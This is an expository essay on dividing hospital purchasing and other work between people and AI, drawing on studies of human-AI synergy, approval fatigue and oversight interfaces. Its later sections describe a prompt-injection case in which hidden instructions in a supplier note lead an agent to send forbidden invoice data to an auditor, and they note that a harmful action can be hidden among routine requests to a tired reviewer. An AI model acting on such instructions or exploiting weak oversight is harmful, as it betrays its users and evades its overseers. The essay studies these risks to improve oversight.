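- *Reversibility* is how far someone can undo the effects. A draft email is reversible, but a sent one is not.
- *Criticality* is how important the task is and how bad a failure would be.
- *Subjectivity* is how far success depends on preference instead of fact, as it does in the design of a logo.

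A small calculation shows how the first three work together. Suppose the model gets 10% of orders wrong, and a review by the manager costs $40 of her time and reduces this to 4%. Undoing a wrong order costs $200 if someone notices in time. The expected cost of errors per order is p[vK + (1 − v)L], where p is the share of orders that are wrong, v is the chance of noticing in time, K is the cost of undoing an error and L is the cost of leaving it. If nobody can undo the order, this cost is pL.

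| Order | Cost if the error stands | Chance of noticing in time | Expected cost without review | Expected cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly error, reversible, easy to check | $3,000 | 90% | $48 | $59 |
| Costly error, reversible, hard to check | $3,000 | 10% | $272 | $149 |
| Costly error, irreversible | $3,000 | – | $300 | $160 |
| Cheap error, irreversible | $300 | – | $30 | $52 |

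The model and the manager are equally able in every row, but a review is worthwhile in only two. Being able to cancel an order helps little if nobody is likely to notice the mistake, so the second row looks much like the third. An irreversible order can go through without a review if little depends on it. The calculation works less well for rare disasters. A hospital may reasonably refuse to weigh a patient's life against $40 of a manager's time, and nobody has good estimates of p for events that have hardly ever happened.

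Subjectivity undermines the error rates themselves, because people can disagree about what counts as an error. If some nurses want thicker gloves and others want a better sense of touch, no one can use records to show that the model chose the wrong glove 10% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues say that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify what counts as good, followed by several rounds of feedback.

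Verifiability also depends on who is checking. Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, sort tasks for generative AI partly by what the user already knows. Someone who could do a task alone can give it to the AI and verify the output, while someone who knows nothing about the task can also delegate it but is prone to accept whatever the AI produces. A hospital can therefore make an order more verifiable by sending it to a nurse who knows which gloves the ward uses.

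Tomašev and colleagues propose a stricter rule, "contract-first decomposition", under which nobody should delegate a task unless someone can verify the outcome precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the system should keep splitting it into smaller tasks until each one matches an available check. "Keep the wards supplied" is too vague to check, but the hospital can split it into a forecast, a quantity, a supplier, a price and a glove size, and check each separately.

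Splitting a task into parts that can each be checked seems sensible for catching a wrong size or price, though it won't catch orders that are each reasonable but together cost too much. It can also leave out whatever is hard to check, such as whether eight weeks of stock is a good target. Somebody still has to judge the whole task, even if only imprecisely.

For irreversible tasks, Tomašev and colleagues call for steeper "authority gradients", meaning larger gaps in authority between those who delegate tasks and those who carry them out. But they report that steep gradients cause errors in aviation and medicine because junior people don't speak up, and they worry that an AI agent may also be reluctant to challenge a bad request. Tighter limits on what an agent may do should therefore come with an easy way for it to question instructions.

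Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, predictable tasks with little at stake, the overhead of careful delegation can exceed the value of the task, and that delegators should skip the procedure for such tasks. For high-stakes tasks, monitoring an AI properly may cost so much that it is cheaper to give the job to a person.

### Dividing the hospital's purchasing

The ordering system should check suppliers and budgets, because these checks have exact answers and come up in every order. The model can forecast glove use without approval, since a forecast alone doesn't commit the hospital to anything and software can compare it with actual use every week. The manager and the finance department should decide how many weeks of stock to hold, because that is partly a matter of preference. The ordering system can then enforce the limits they choose.

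Routine glove orders are harder to assign. If the supplier allows free cancellation until it dispatches the boxes the next morning, the model could place small orders at level 6, with a cap on the weekly total and the manager able to stop them overnight. But the cancellation period helps only if she is likely to notice an error, and the stock record contains nothing about ward closures. The hospital should first give both her and the model a list of planned closures. Until it does, the orders are reversible but hard to verify, and she should keep approving them one by one. A nurse can choose the glove sizes.

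A two-year contract with a single glove supplier is expensive and very hard to undo. The model can compare the bids, but a director should choose, with enough time to study the contract and the power to change its terms.

An emergency order for a scarce drug is also critical, but requiring approval for it could do harm. If stock runs low on a Saturday night and the order waits until Monday, the damage may be irreversible, while an unnecessary order costs only money. The hospital could have a pharmacist approve a fixed emergency quantity in advance and let the ordering system buy it as soon as stock falls below a set level. The pharmacist would still decide anything beyond that quantity, including which patients should get the drug if the supplier has none.

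## Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

A hospital that divides its ordering between a manager and a model can compare the results with what each would achieve alone. The pair can easily do better than the manager but worse than the model.

Let H be the average performance of people working alone, A that of the AI alone, and T that of the two together, all on the same task. Then:

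augmentation = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, A)

There is *augmentation* if T − H is above zero, so that people with AI perform better than people alone. There is *synergy* if T − max(H, A) is above zero, so that they perform better than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. Two of them came out very differently:

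| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people a lot with the hotel reviews, but the AI alone would have been more accurate. The two measures can differ only when the AI is better than people, because otherwise max(H, A) is H. A study that never tests the AI alone therefore can't establish synergy.

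Augmentation may still be the more useful measure where the law or safety requires a person to decide, since using the AI alone is not an option. Synergy also has limits as a goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that it is relative, so two poor performers can achieve it by doing slightly less poorly together. It also doesn't account for the size or cost of the gain. If the manager's review makes one more order in 100 correct and costs $40 of her time per order, the hospital pays $4,000 for each error it avoids.

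### What the experiments show on average

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual results vary. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

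People with AI did better than people alone, with g = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, with g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). On the imaginary test, people with AI would score 5.3 points higher than people alone and 3.5 points lower than the better of the two. These differences come from different sets of experiments, so adding them doesn't give the AI's lead over people.

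Vaccaro and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2024. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). That analysis covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, most of which used non-generative AI. Almost none of the studies appear in both analyses, so the shortfall is not limited to one generation of AI.

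The newer result is fairly robust. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed 8 outliers from the 54 experiments that had tested AI alone, the shortfall shrank to −0.20 but didn't disappear. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system from another developer re-examined the effect sizes from 30 papers and found no errors. A bigger limitation is that the experiments differ greatly in their tasks, people and AI systems, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the AI systems in it are weaker than current ones.

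Whether the combination beats both people and AI depends heavily on which of them is better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of these arrangements. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own. If so, as AI improves, it will be harder for arrangements in which a person makes the final decision to beat both, because the AI will more often be the better of the two.

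Dividing the work may do better than having both sides work on the whole task. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). This is encouraging for allocations such as giving a forecast to the model and a choice of glove size to a nurse. But Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis contained only three experiments that fixed the division beforehand, and their average gain was indistinguishable from zero. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to share a task with an AI or to divide it.

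### Right and wrong overrides

Synergy depends entirely on what happens when the person and the AI disagree, provided that the final decision follows them whenever they agree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove this for yes-or-no decisions. In that case:

T − A = share of cases where the person rightly overrides the AI − share where the person wrongly overrides it

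T − H = share of cases where the AI's advice corrects the person − share where it misleads the person

People and AI achieve synergy only when they do better together than either does alone. Campagner and colleagues tested for this in seven clinical datasets, in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision.

| Diagnosis | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final decision | Synergy |
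|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions | 76% | 80% | 77% | No |
| Heartbeat patterns | 59% | 70% | 66% | No |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | No |
| Inflamed lesions in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | No |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | Yes |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | Yes |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | Yes |

When radiologists in the knee study kept their own diagnosis against the AI's advice, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so their final decisions were less accurate than the AI's. When doctors in the colorectal study did the same, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. In all seven studies, the AI's advice helped more often than it misled, so every group of doctors did better with the AI than alone. But there was synergy only where the doctors alone were at least slightly better than the AI, which is what the 2024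 analysis would suggest. The largest gain, for spinal fractures, comes from a study of only seven orthopaedists, and several of the studies used simulated AI.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also lose accuracy through *correlation neglect*, which means treating the AI's evidence as new when they have already seen the same facts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one, considered alone, implies a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

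Now suppose the doctor and the AI look at the same X-ray, and the AI flags exactly the patients the doctor flags. The AI's flag then adds no information, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the flag as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83.1%.

The model that Amin and colleagues develop shows how this affects the choice between a person, an AI and both. Suppose that the hospital's manager and its language model each estimate glove use from a number of facts, all equally noisy. General knowledge about glove use, which both of them have, is worth 10 facts, and the manager has seen 10 others. The language model has n facts, and she has already seen a share λ of them. If she counts them all as new, she behaves as if she had N = 20 + n separate facts, and her average squared error is

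v/N + 2λnv/N²

where v is the squared error of an estimate based on a single fact. The first term is the error she would have if all N facts really were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap. With v = 10,000 (an error of 100 boxes) and λ = ⅔, the average squared errors are:

| Facts the language model has | New to the manager | Manager alone | Language model alone | Together, counting repeats as new | Together, allowing for repeats |
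|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 500 | 769 | 510 | 491 |
| 9 | 3 | 500 | 526 | 488 | 462 |
| 12 | 4 | 500 | 455 | 469 | 438 |

A language model with three facts makes the manager's forecasts worse, even though one of those facts is new to her. With nine facts, there is synergy. With 12, the hospital does best to use the language model's forecast alone. If the manager learned to allow for repeated facts, there would be synergy in every row.

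More generally, Amin and colleagues find that even a weak AI helps if the person already has less than half of the AI's evidence. If the person has more than half, a weak AI does harm and only a stronger one helps. Above a higher limit, three-quarters in this example, the pair never beats the better of the two. Their model also implies that a good enough AI should work alone wherever there is some overlap, but this is because the person in the model never learns to discount shared evidence.

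*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, while giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. The AI outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*. But the radiologists gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. Agarwal and colleagues reported the same findings in a revised version in August 2026.

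Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, each case should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Learning to defer divides cases in the same way. Another remedy is to change what the AI contributes. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI may help people more if it draws on information they don't already have. In the hospital, if the manager already reads the stock record, a model that tracked suppliers' delays might be more useful to her than one that analysed the record slightly better.

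### An ordering formula, a language model and people

An experiment on ordering stock did find synergy, and its set-up is close to the hospital's. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) combined a language model and people with a standard rule-based ordering formula. They first built a benchmark of 1,320 ordering problems, 720 with artificial demand and 600 based on sales at the clothing retailer H&M.

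Each problem concerns one product over about 50 periods. Every sale earns a fixed profit, every leftover item costs money to store, and unmet demand is lost. Orders arrive immediately in some problems and after four periods in others. In the rest, the delay is unpredictable and each order has a one-in-four chance of never arriving.

The formula estimates average demand and its variability from all past periods. It sets a stock target equal to the expected demand until the order arrives, plus a safety margin that is larger when demand varies more or when a lost sale costs more relative to storage. It then orders the target minus everything in stock or on its way, up to a cap. It cannot detect that demand has changed or that an order is lost.

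Baek and colleagues tested four arrangements without people. The score is profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand and never storing anything, and an overall loss counts as zero. These are the averages with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the language model:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 |
| Language model estimates demand and delivery time, formula calculates the order | 0.501 |
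| Formula suggests an order, language model makes the final choice | 0.538 |

The combinations did better because the formula and the language model made mistakes in different situations. In one problem, the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 items as on their way. Several shipments had been lost, and only 390 items were coming. The language model detected this and ordered 210. In another problem, demand varied randomly around 100. After three periods of 122, 121 and 145, the language model treated the increase as permanent and forecast about 145 to 150, but demand over the next five periods was between 63 and 115. The formula was much less prone to this error because it weights all past periods equally.

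Whether the language model or the formula should make the final choice depended on how predictable the deliveries were. When they were predictable, the best arrangement was for the language model to forecast and the formula to calculate. When orders could go missing, that arrangement scored only 0.218, while letting the language model adjust the formula's suggestion scored 0.385. The results also depended on which language model was used. The same arrangement did best overall with Grok 4.1 Fast, but with GPT-5 Mini the three arrangements that used a language model scored almost the same.

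Baek and colleagues then had 69 people play an ordering game in a classroom, with swimwear, blazers and trousers as the products. Each person was supposed to play one game in each of three modes, randomly assigned to the products, and the researchers obtained 187 results. They also ran the automated arrangements on the same three products.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
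| Formula | Nothing | 0.376 |
| Formula, then language model | Nothing | 0.482 |
| Formula, then person | Chooses every order | 0.466 |
| Formula, then language model, then person | Sees both suggestions and the language model's reasons, and chooses every order | 0.534 |
| Formula, then language model with guidance | May write advice every four periods | 0.464 |

These scores cover three products, so they are not comparable with the averages over 1,320 problems. People with the language model scored 0.534, against 0.466 for people without it and 0.482 for the language model without people. For each product, Baek and colleagues compared people using the language model with the better of the other two, and found an average gain of 0.050, or about 10%. That is synergy, but the people without the language model still had the formula's recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show how people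 would have done with no help.

### How many individuals gained

People using AI can score higher on average than either people or AI alone, even if no individual beats the better of their own solo score and the AI's. Suppose one player scores 0.40 alone, another scores 0.60, and the AI scores 0.50. If the weaker player copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 0.50 and 0.60. Their average is then 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the two players alone and 0.50 for the AI.

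Baek and colleagues could not check this directly, because nobody played the same product both with and without the language model. Instead they derived a lower bound on the share of people who gained. Let F(t) be the share of people for whom the better of their own score without the language model and the AI's score is at most t. Let G(t) be the share who score at most t with the language model's help. Then, for every t:

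share who gain ≥ F(t) − G(t)

For example, if 80% of people could score at most 0.50 without combining their efforts with the AI's, and only 30% score 0.50 or less when they do, at least 50% must have gained. The most informative bound comes from the score where the first percentage exceeds the second by the most.

The bound was 60.5% for swimwear, 30.2% for blazers and 35.9% for trousers. The swimwear figure is convincing, but the other two are weaker evidence than they look because each product had only about 21 players in each mode. Two groups of that size from the same population would show a widest gap of about 17 percentage points on average by chance. The average gain per person was clearly above zero only for swimwear. For blazers, where the language model did well without help, the estimate was slightly negative, so some players probably gained while others lost.

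### Choosing every order or giving occasional advice

Players who chose every order scored 0.534, while those who could only advise the language model every four periods scored 0.464. Both groups noticed much the same problems. In the trousers game, where a quarter of orders never arrived, one adviser wrote that "some orders may never arrive, make more generous orders". Players with the final choice could act on this at once by typing a larger number, but an adviser had to wait for the next pause and then rely on the model to turn the advice into a suitable quantity.

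Choosing the orders themselves also let players keep the language model's suggestion unless they saw a reason to change it. Their changes were often largest just after a jump in demand. They ordered fewer blazers in summer than the model suggested and more as autumn approached, and they raised the trouser orders when the model failed to detect missing shipments.

The language model scored 0.482 without guidance, so advice may not have helped at all. But the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the final say, because the advisers also intervened less often and in words instead of numbers. Letting some players write advice in every period and others set the quantity in every fourth period would separate these effects. Baek and colleagues accept that more frequent or more structured guidance could narrow the gap or reverse it.

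### Stronger models and costlier errors

The benchmark used fast, inexpensive language models, and much stronger ones are now available. Suppose a person corrects half of an AI's errors but spoils 5% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the person corrects 10 percentage points of errors and spoils 4 points of correct answers, which raises accuracy to 86%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the person corrects 2.5 points and spoils 4.75, so accuracy falls to 92.75%. At these rates, the person lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than about 91% of the time. The rates would change as people learned to override a better AI less often, or found its remaining errors harder to spot.

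The players in the game seem especially easy for a stronger model to overtake. They had almost no information that the language model lacked, and Baek and colleagues found that the players added value through the same kind of reasoning as the model, by noticing shifts in demand, seasons and lost orders. The hospital's manager has a more lasting advantage, because even a model that reasoned better could not infer a ward closure from the stock record.

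Feedback may be one reason the game went better than most experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The average effect was 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, the averages were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

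Players in the inventory game received both explanations and feedback. They read the language model's reasons and saw actual demand after every order, including demand they had failed to meet, which a hospital's stock record would not show.

The scores are also of little use for judging arrangements where a single error can be disastrous. They average profit over many periods, and any overall loss counts as zero. Two arrangements could have the same average even if one occasionally ran out of stock for weeks. That may not matter much for clothes, but a hospital ordering a scarce drug would need to compare how often each arrangement leaves patients without it. Such shortages might be too rare to show up in a classroom game, or even in a year of the hospital's records.

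## What human approval catches and what it misses

In the inventory game, players typed a quantity for every order. But approving an order takes only a click, and a person can click without deciding anything. An approval counts as a decision only if the person would have refused a bad proposal. To do that, they need the relevant facts, the time and competence to judge them, and the power to refuse.

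A reviewer needs to know more than the request on the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) says the reviewer must know what the user originally allowed, exactly what is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that a reviewer must judge each step as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's goal, plan and previous actions. A manager with 18 seconds for each order can't do much of this.

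Someone who has all four may still not use them. One way to test this is to slip in a bad proposal and see whether the person refuses it.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, describes a test of this kind that Anthropic ran on Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, which traditionally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

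Anthropic compared the testers with its classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action without asking anyone. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Together, the people and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the people alone would have stopped, and 0.6 points more than the classifier alone.

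The people were also less likely to catch a command if the classifier had missed it. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it allowed, but they caught only 6. Perhaps the commands that the classifier labeled harmless also looked harmless to people.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is what *approval fatigue* would produce, with people paying less attention to each request as the requests pile up. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Some of the decline may also have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were those who clicked fastest from the start.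 Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random.

The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own code, and someone who believes a test environment is safe has little reason to refuse anything in it. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results give a group average but can't show who reliably catches such commands, or whether catching one makes a person more alert to the next.

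A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test. A fair comparison between Anthropic's classifier and people would also count the harmless commands each stopped, but Anthropic doesn't report those figures for the study. Anthropic was also testing its own product, in an article announcing that the product would become the default.

Anthropic also looked at real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But an AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation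 doesn't keep people safe. He points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that it resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

I would not take 13.6% as the rate for human approval in general.

Players of a browser game did far better. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses more than 40,000 rounds in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, but about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them.

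People miss threats much more often when threats are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested this with a task like baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary work, so reviewers probably catch a larger share of them in the game than they would at work. The game and Anthropic's test differ in too many other ways for rarity to explain the whole gap between their results.

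About 35% of the game's players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. In 65% of cases, they approved a command with a harmless-sounding name that sent data to an outside server, even though the log just above the prompt showed what it would do.

### Users reject plans more often than single actions

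Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the 3% figure as a sign that many people approve actions by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the approval rate for single actions at 93%, so it has since risen to 97%.

The rejection rate alone doesn't show how carefully people review commands. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would reject few of them. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who rejected 3% would turn down 30, and at least 29 of those would be harmless. The planted commands are better evidence because they show what people do when refusal is clearly right.

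Plans also give people more to object to than a command to list some files does. A user can dislike the approach, remember a requirement or want the steps in another order. The 39% therefore includes a lot of ordinary changes of mind, but it still shows that people use their power to refuse when they have a view on the question.

This is a reason to ask people about fewer, larger choices, although mistakes in individual orders can then go unnoticed, as they could under the hospital's quarterly plan.

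Asking people to approve every detail can also lead them to turn off the prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An organisation that counts each prompt as a human check may therefore have fewer checks than it thinks.

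### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A reviewer can examine every request carefully and still approve something the user has forbidden. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

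The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent may send files, and the file has an ordinary name. The request breaks the user's rule only because of what went into the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited address, is visible in the request itself. The hospital's two orders for $9,600 are similar because only their total is a problem.

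In a study published in November 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules.

| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
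| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The above, plus the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The above, plus the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Hossain and colleagues designed the fourth interface. For the invoices, it displays a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It links this statement to the steps that support it, but the reviewer must judge whether the transfer breaks the rule.

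Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of organising the facts, because both groups had the same information. After adjusting for the task and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the new interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it's still possible that the interface made no difference or did slight harm. Hossain and colleagues also had not registered the analysis in advance.

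The larger drop, from 55.0% to 32.5%, came with added information, which took time to review. At 33 seconds per order, the manager would need almost two hours for the 200 orders she now approves in one hour. Reviewers still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half of all requests were unsafe. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 such requests with the new interface, the same number as with the log.

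The reviewers were given consequence statements that the researchers knew to be correct. In real use, software would have to work out those consequences, so Hossain and colleagues tested their automated monitor separately. The monitor records which files and data each new file was made from, and compares the result of a proposed action with the user's rule. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It raised 5 false alarms on 120 legitimate actions.

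They then let the monitor block actions with no person involved. The number of runs under attack in which one agent carried out unauthorised actions fell from 52 of 120 to 6, and for a second agent it fell from 58 to 7. Each agent also completed 4 fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The drop in unauthorised actions is a larger gain than any interface produced, but the agents used small language models and the test assumed a complete record of their actions. When some of the record was missing, the monitor caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 69 when it was complete.

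Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the "unknown" cases to a person, along with a statement of what evidence is missing. The reviewer would then handle the cases the monitor can't resolve, and would have far fewer requests to read.

### How many requests one person can judge

Each request that a person reviews uses some of the attention available for the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C requests and then tires. The chance of catching a dangerous action at request number n is

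max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th request, half of them at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th on.

Suppose the hospital manager tires in this way, and 100 orders arrive over a day, with 10 bad ones spread evenly among them. The hospital can send her every order, or use software to approve the 60 that look safest and send her the other 40.

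| Orders sent to the manager | Bad orders among them | Bad orders she catches | Bad orders that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 40, if the software selects well | 8 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 40, selected at random | 4 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

Reviewing fewer orders stops more of the bad ones only if the software is reasonably good at selecting which ones to review. Here, the 40 orders it selects have to include at least 6 of the 10 bad ones. Otherwise, the hospital does better to have her read every order, even though she gets tired.

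Turan ran a similar calculation on 125 actions by coding agents, with an AI model scoring the risk of each. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. Turan also points out that someone could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding a harmful action among routine requests.

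These results come from a model, not from measurements of people. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, and the conclusion that reviewing everything is worse follows largely from that assumption. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which fits badly with Anthropic's testers, who caught about 17% when fresh. If a rested reviewer misses most of the danger, giving her fewer things to review helps much less than the model implies.

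Human attention is nonetheless scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of the code back for revision. Review became the bottleneck, so part of the productivity gain never reached the finished software. In those firms, limited attention seems to have delayed work rather than led reviewers to wave it through.

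Not every decline in care is due to AI. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agents. Without that comparison group, the change would have looked like complacency caused by the agents.

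### Good explanations and false confidence

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which 50 professional mammogram readers interpreted cases with and without an automated detection tool. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the tool than without it. Six is a small sample, but these are the readers a hospital would most want checking the machine.

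People can also follow a machine without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to examine data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four choices of method, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the expected rate would have been 50%.

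Those four coin flips were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Yet more than half of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Since both options were defensible, following the agent didn't make the analysts less accurate, and this isn't automation bias in the strict sense. But it undermines the common safeguard of requiring written reasons. If the hospital required the manager to explain each approval, she could give a good reason by repeating the model's, and sincerely believe it was her own.

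*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of whether showing people more of an agent's work helps them oversee it. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent searched the web to answer questions, and participants could read a *trace*, a record of its steps and reasoning.

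One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find the actual price. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared ways of summarising the trace. People recognised only 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed between the designs. Several people who accepted wrong answers said the process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart mostly showed the agent's plan, which can be sensible even when the agent carries out a step badly.

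For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with links to the evidence in the trace. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% against 73%. What changed was how sure people felt, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
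| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
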